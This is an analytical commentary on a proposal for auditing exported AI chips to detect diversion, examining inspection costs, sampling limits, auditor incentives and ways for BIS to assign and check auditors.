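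About 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. Grunewald treats this cost as an upper bound because auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods.

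The cost estimate looks optimistic for a thorough audit. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, which leaves roughly $3,000 for each. That might pay for a short visit by a local inspector, but probably not for two engineers to spend several days testing 59 servers. The 95 per cent also depends on what the visit can detect. A sample of 59 from a site with 7,000 chips would include one particular missing chip less than 1 per cent of the time, so the estimate is more believable for the diversion of a large part of a site. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only 0.05 per cent of the price, so the proposal doesn't depend on the exact cost.

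The main difficulty with these audits is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An honest importer wants a quick, cheap audit and a smuggler wants one that finds nothing, so both will tend to avoid the auditor who is most suspicious of importers. Competition among auditors could therefore reduce the quality of audits as well as their price. An auditor with one very large client may also hesitate to send BIS a report that would end the contract.

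The threat of a penalty for not following the plan helps, but it may not affect an auditor who follows the plan without much curiosity. If the plan requires checking 59 serial numbers, the auditor can comply fully by reading 59 labels on dummy servers. The plan should specify who supplies the list of serial numbers, when the auditor reveals the selection and how many machines the auditor has to power up.

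BIS could also have importers pay a fixed fee into a common fund instead of choosing their own auditors. It could then assign an accredited auditor to each site at random and change the auditor every year or two. The auditor should send the results to BIS before showing them to the importer. These changes would remove some of the market competition that Grunewald hopes will improve audit methods, but auditors could still compete for accreditation by finding more of the dummies in blind tests.

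BIS would still need to check the auditors. It could repeat 5 per cent of the inspections, without telling the auditor which ones, and compare the results. If BIS found dummies at a site an auditor had passed, it would know which of that auditor's other sites to visit next. The repeat inspections would mean 42 visits a year for each million chips, about 2 per cent of the number of end-use checks BIS made in 2025. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the whole programme.
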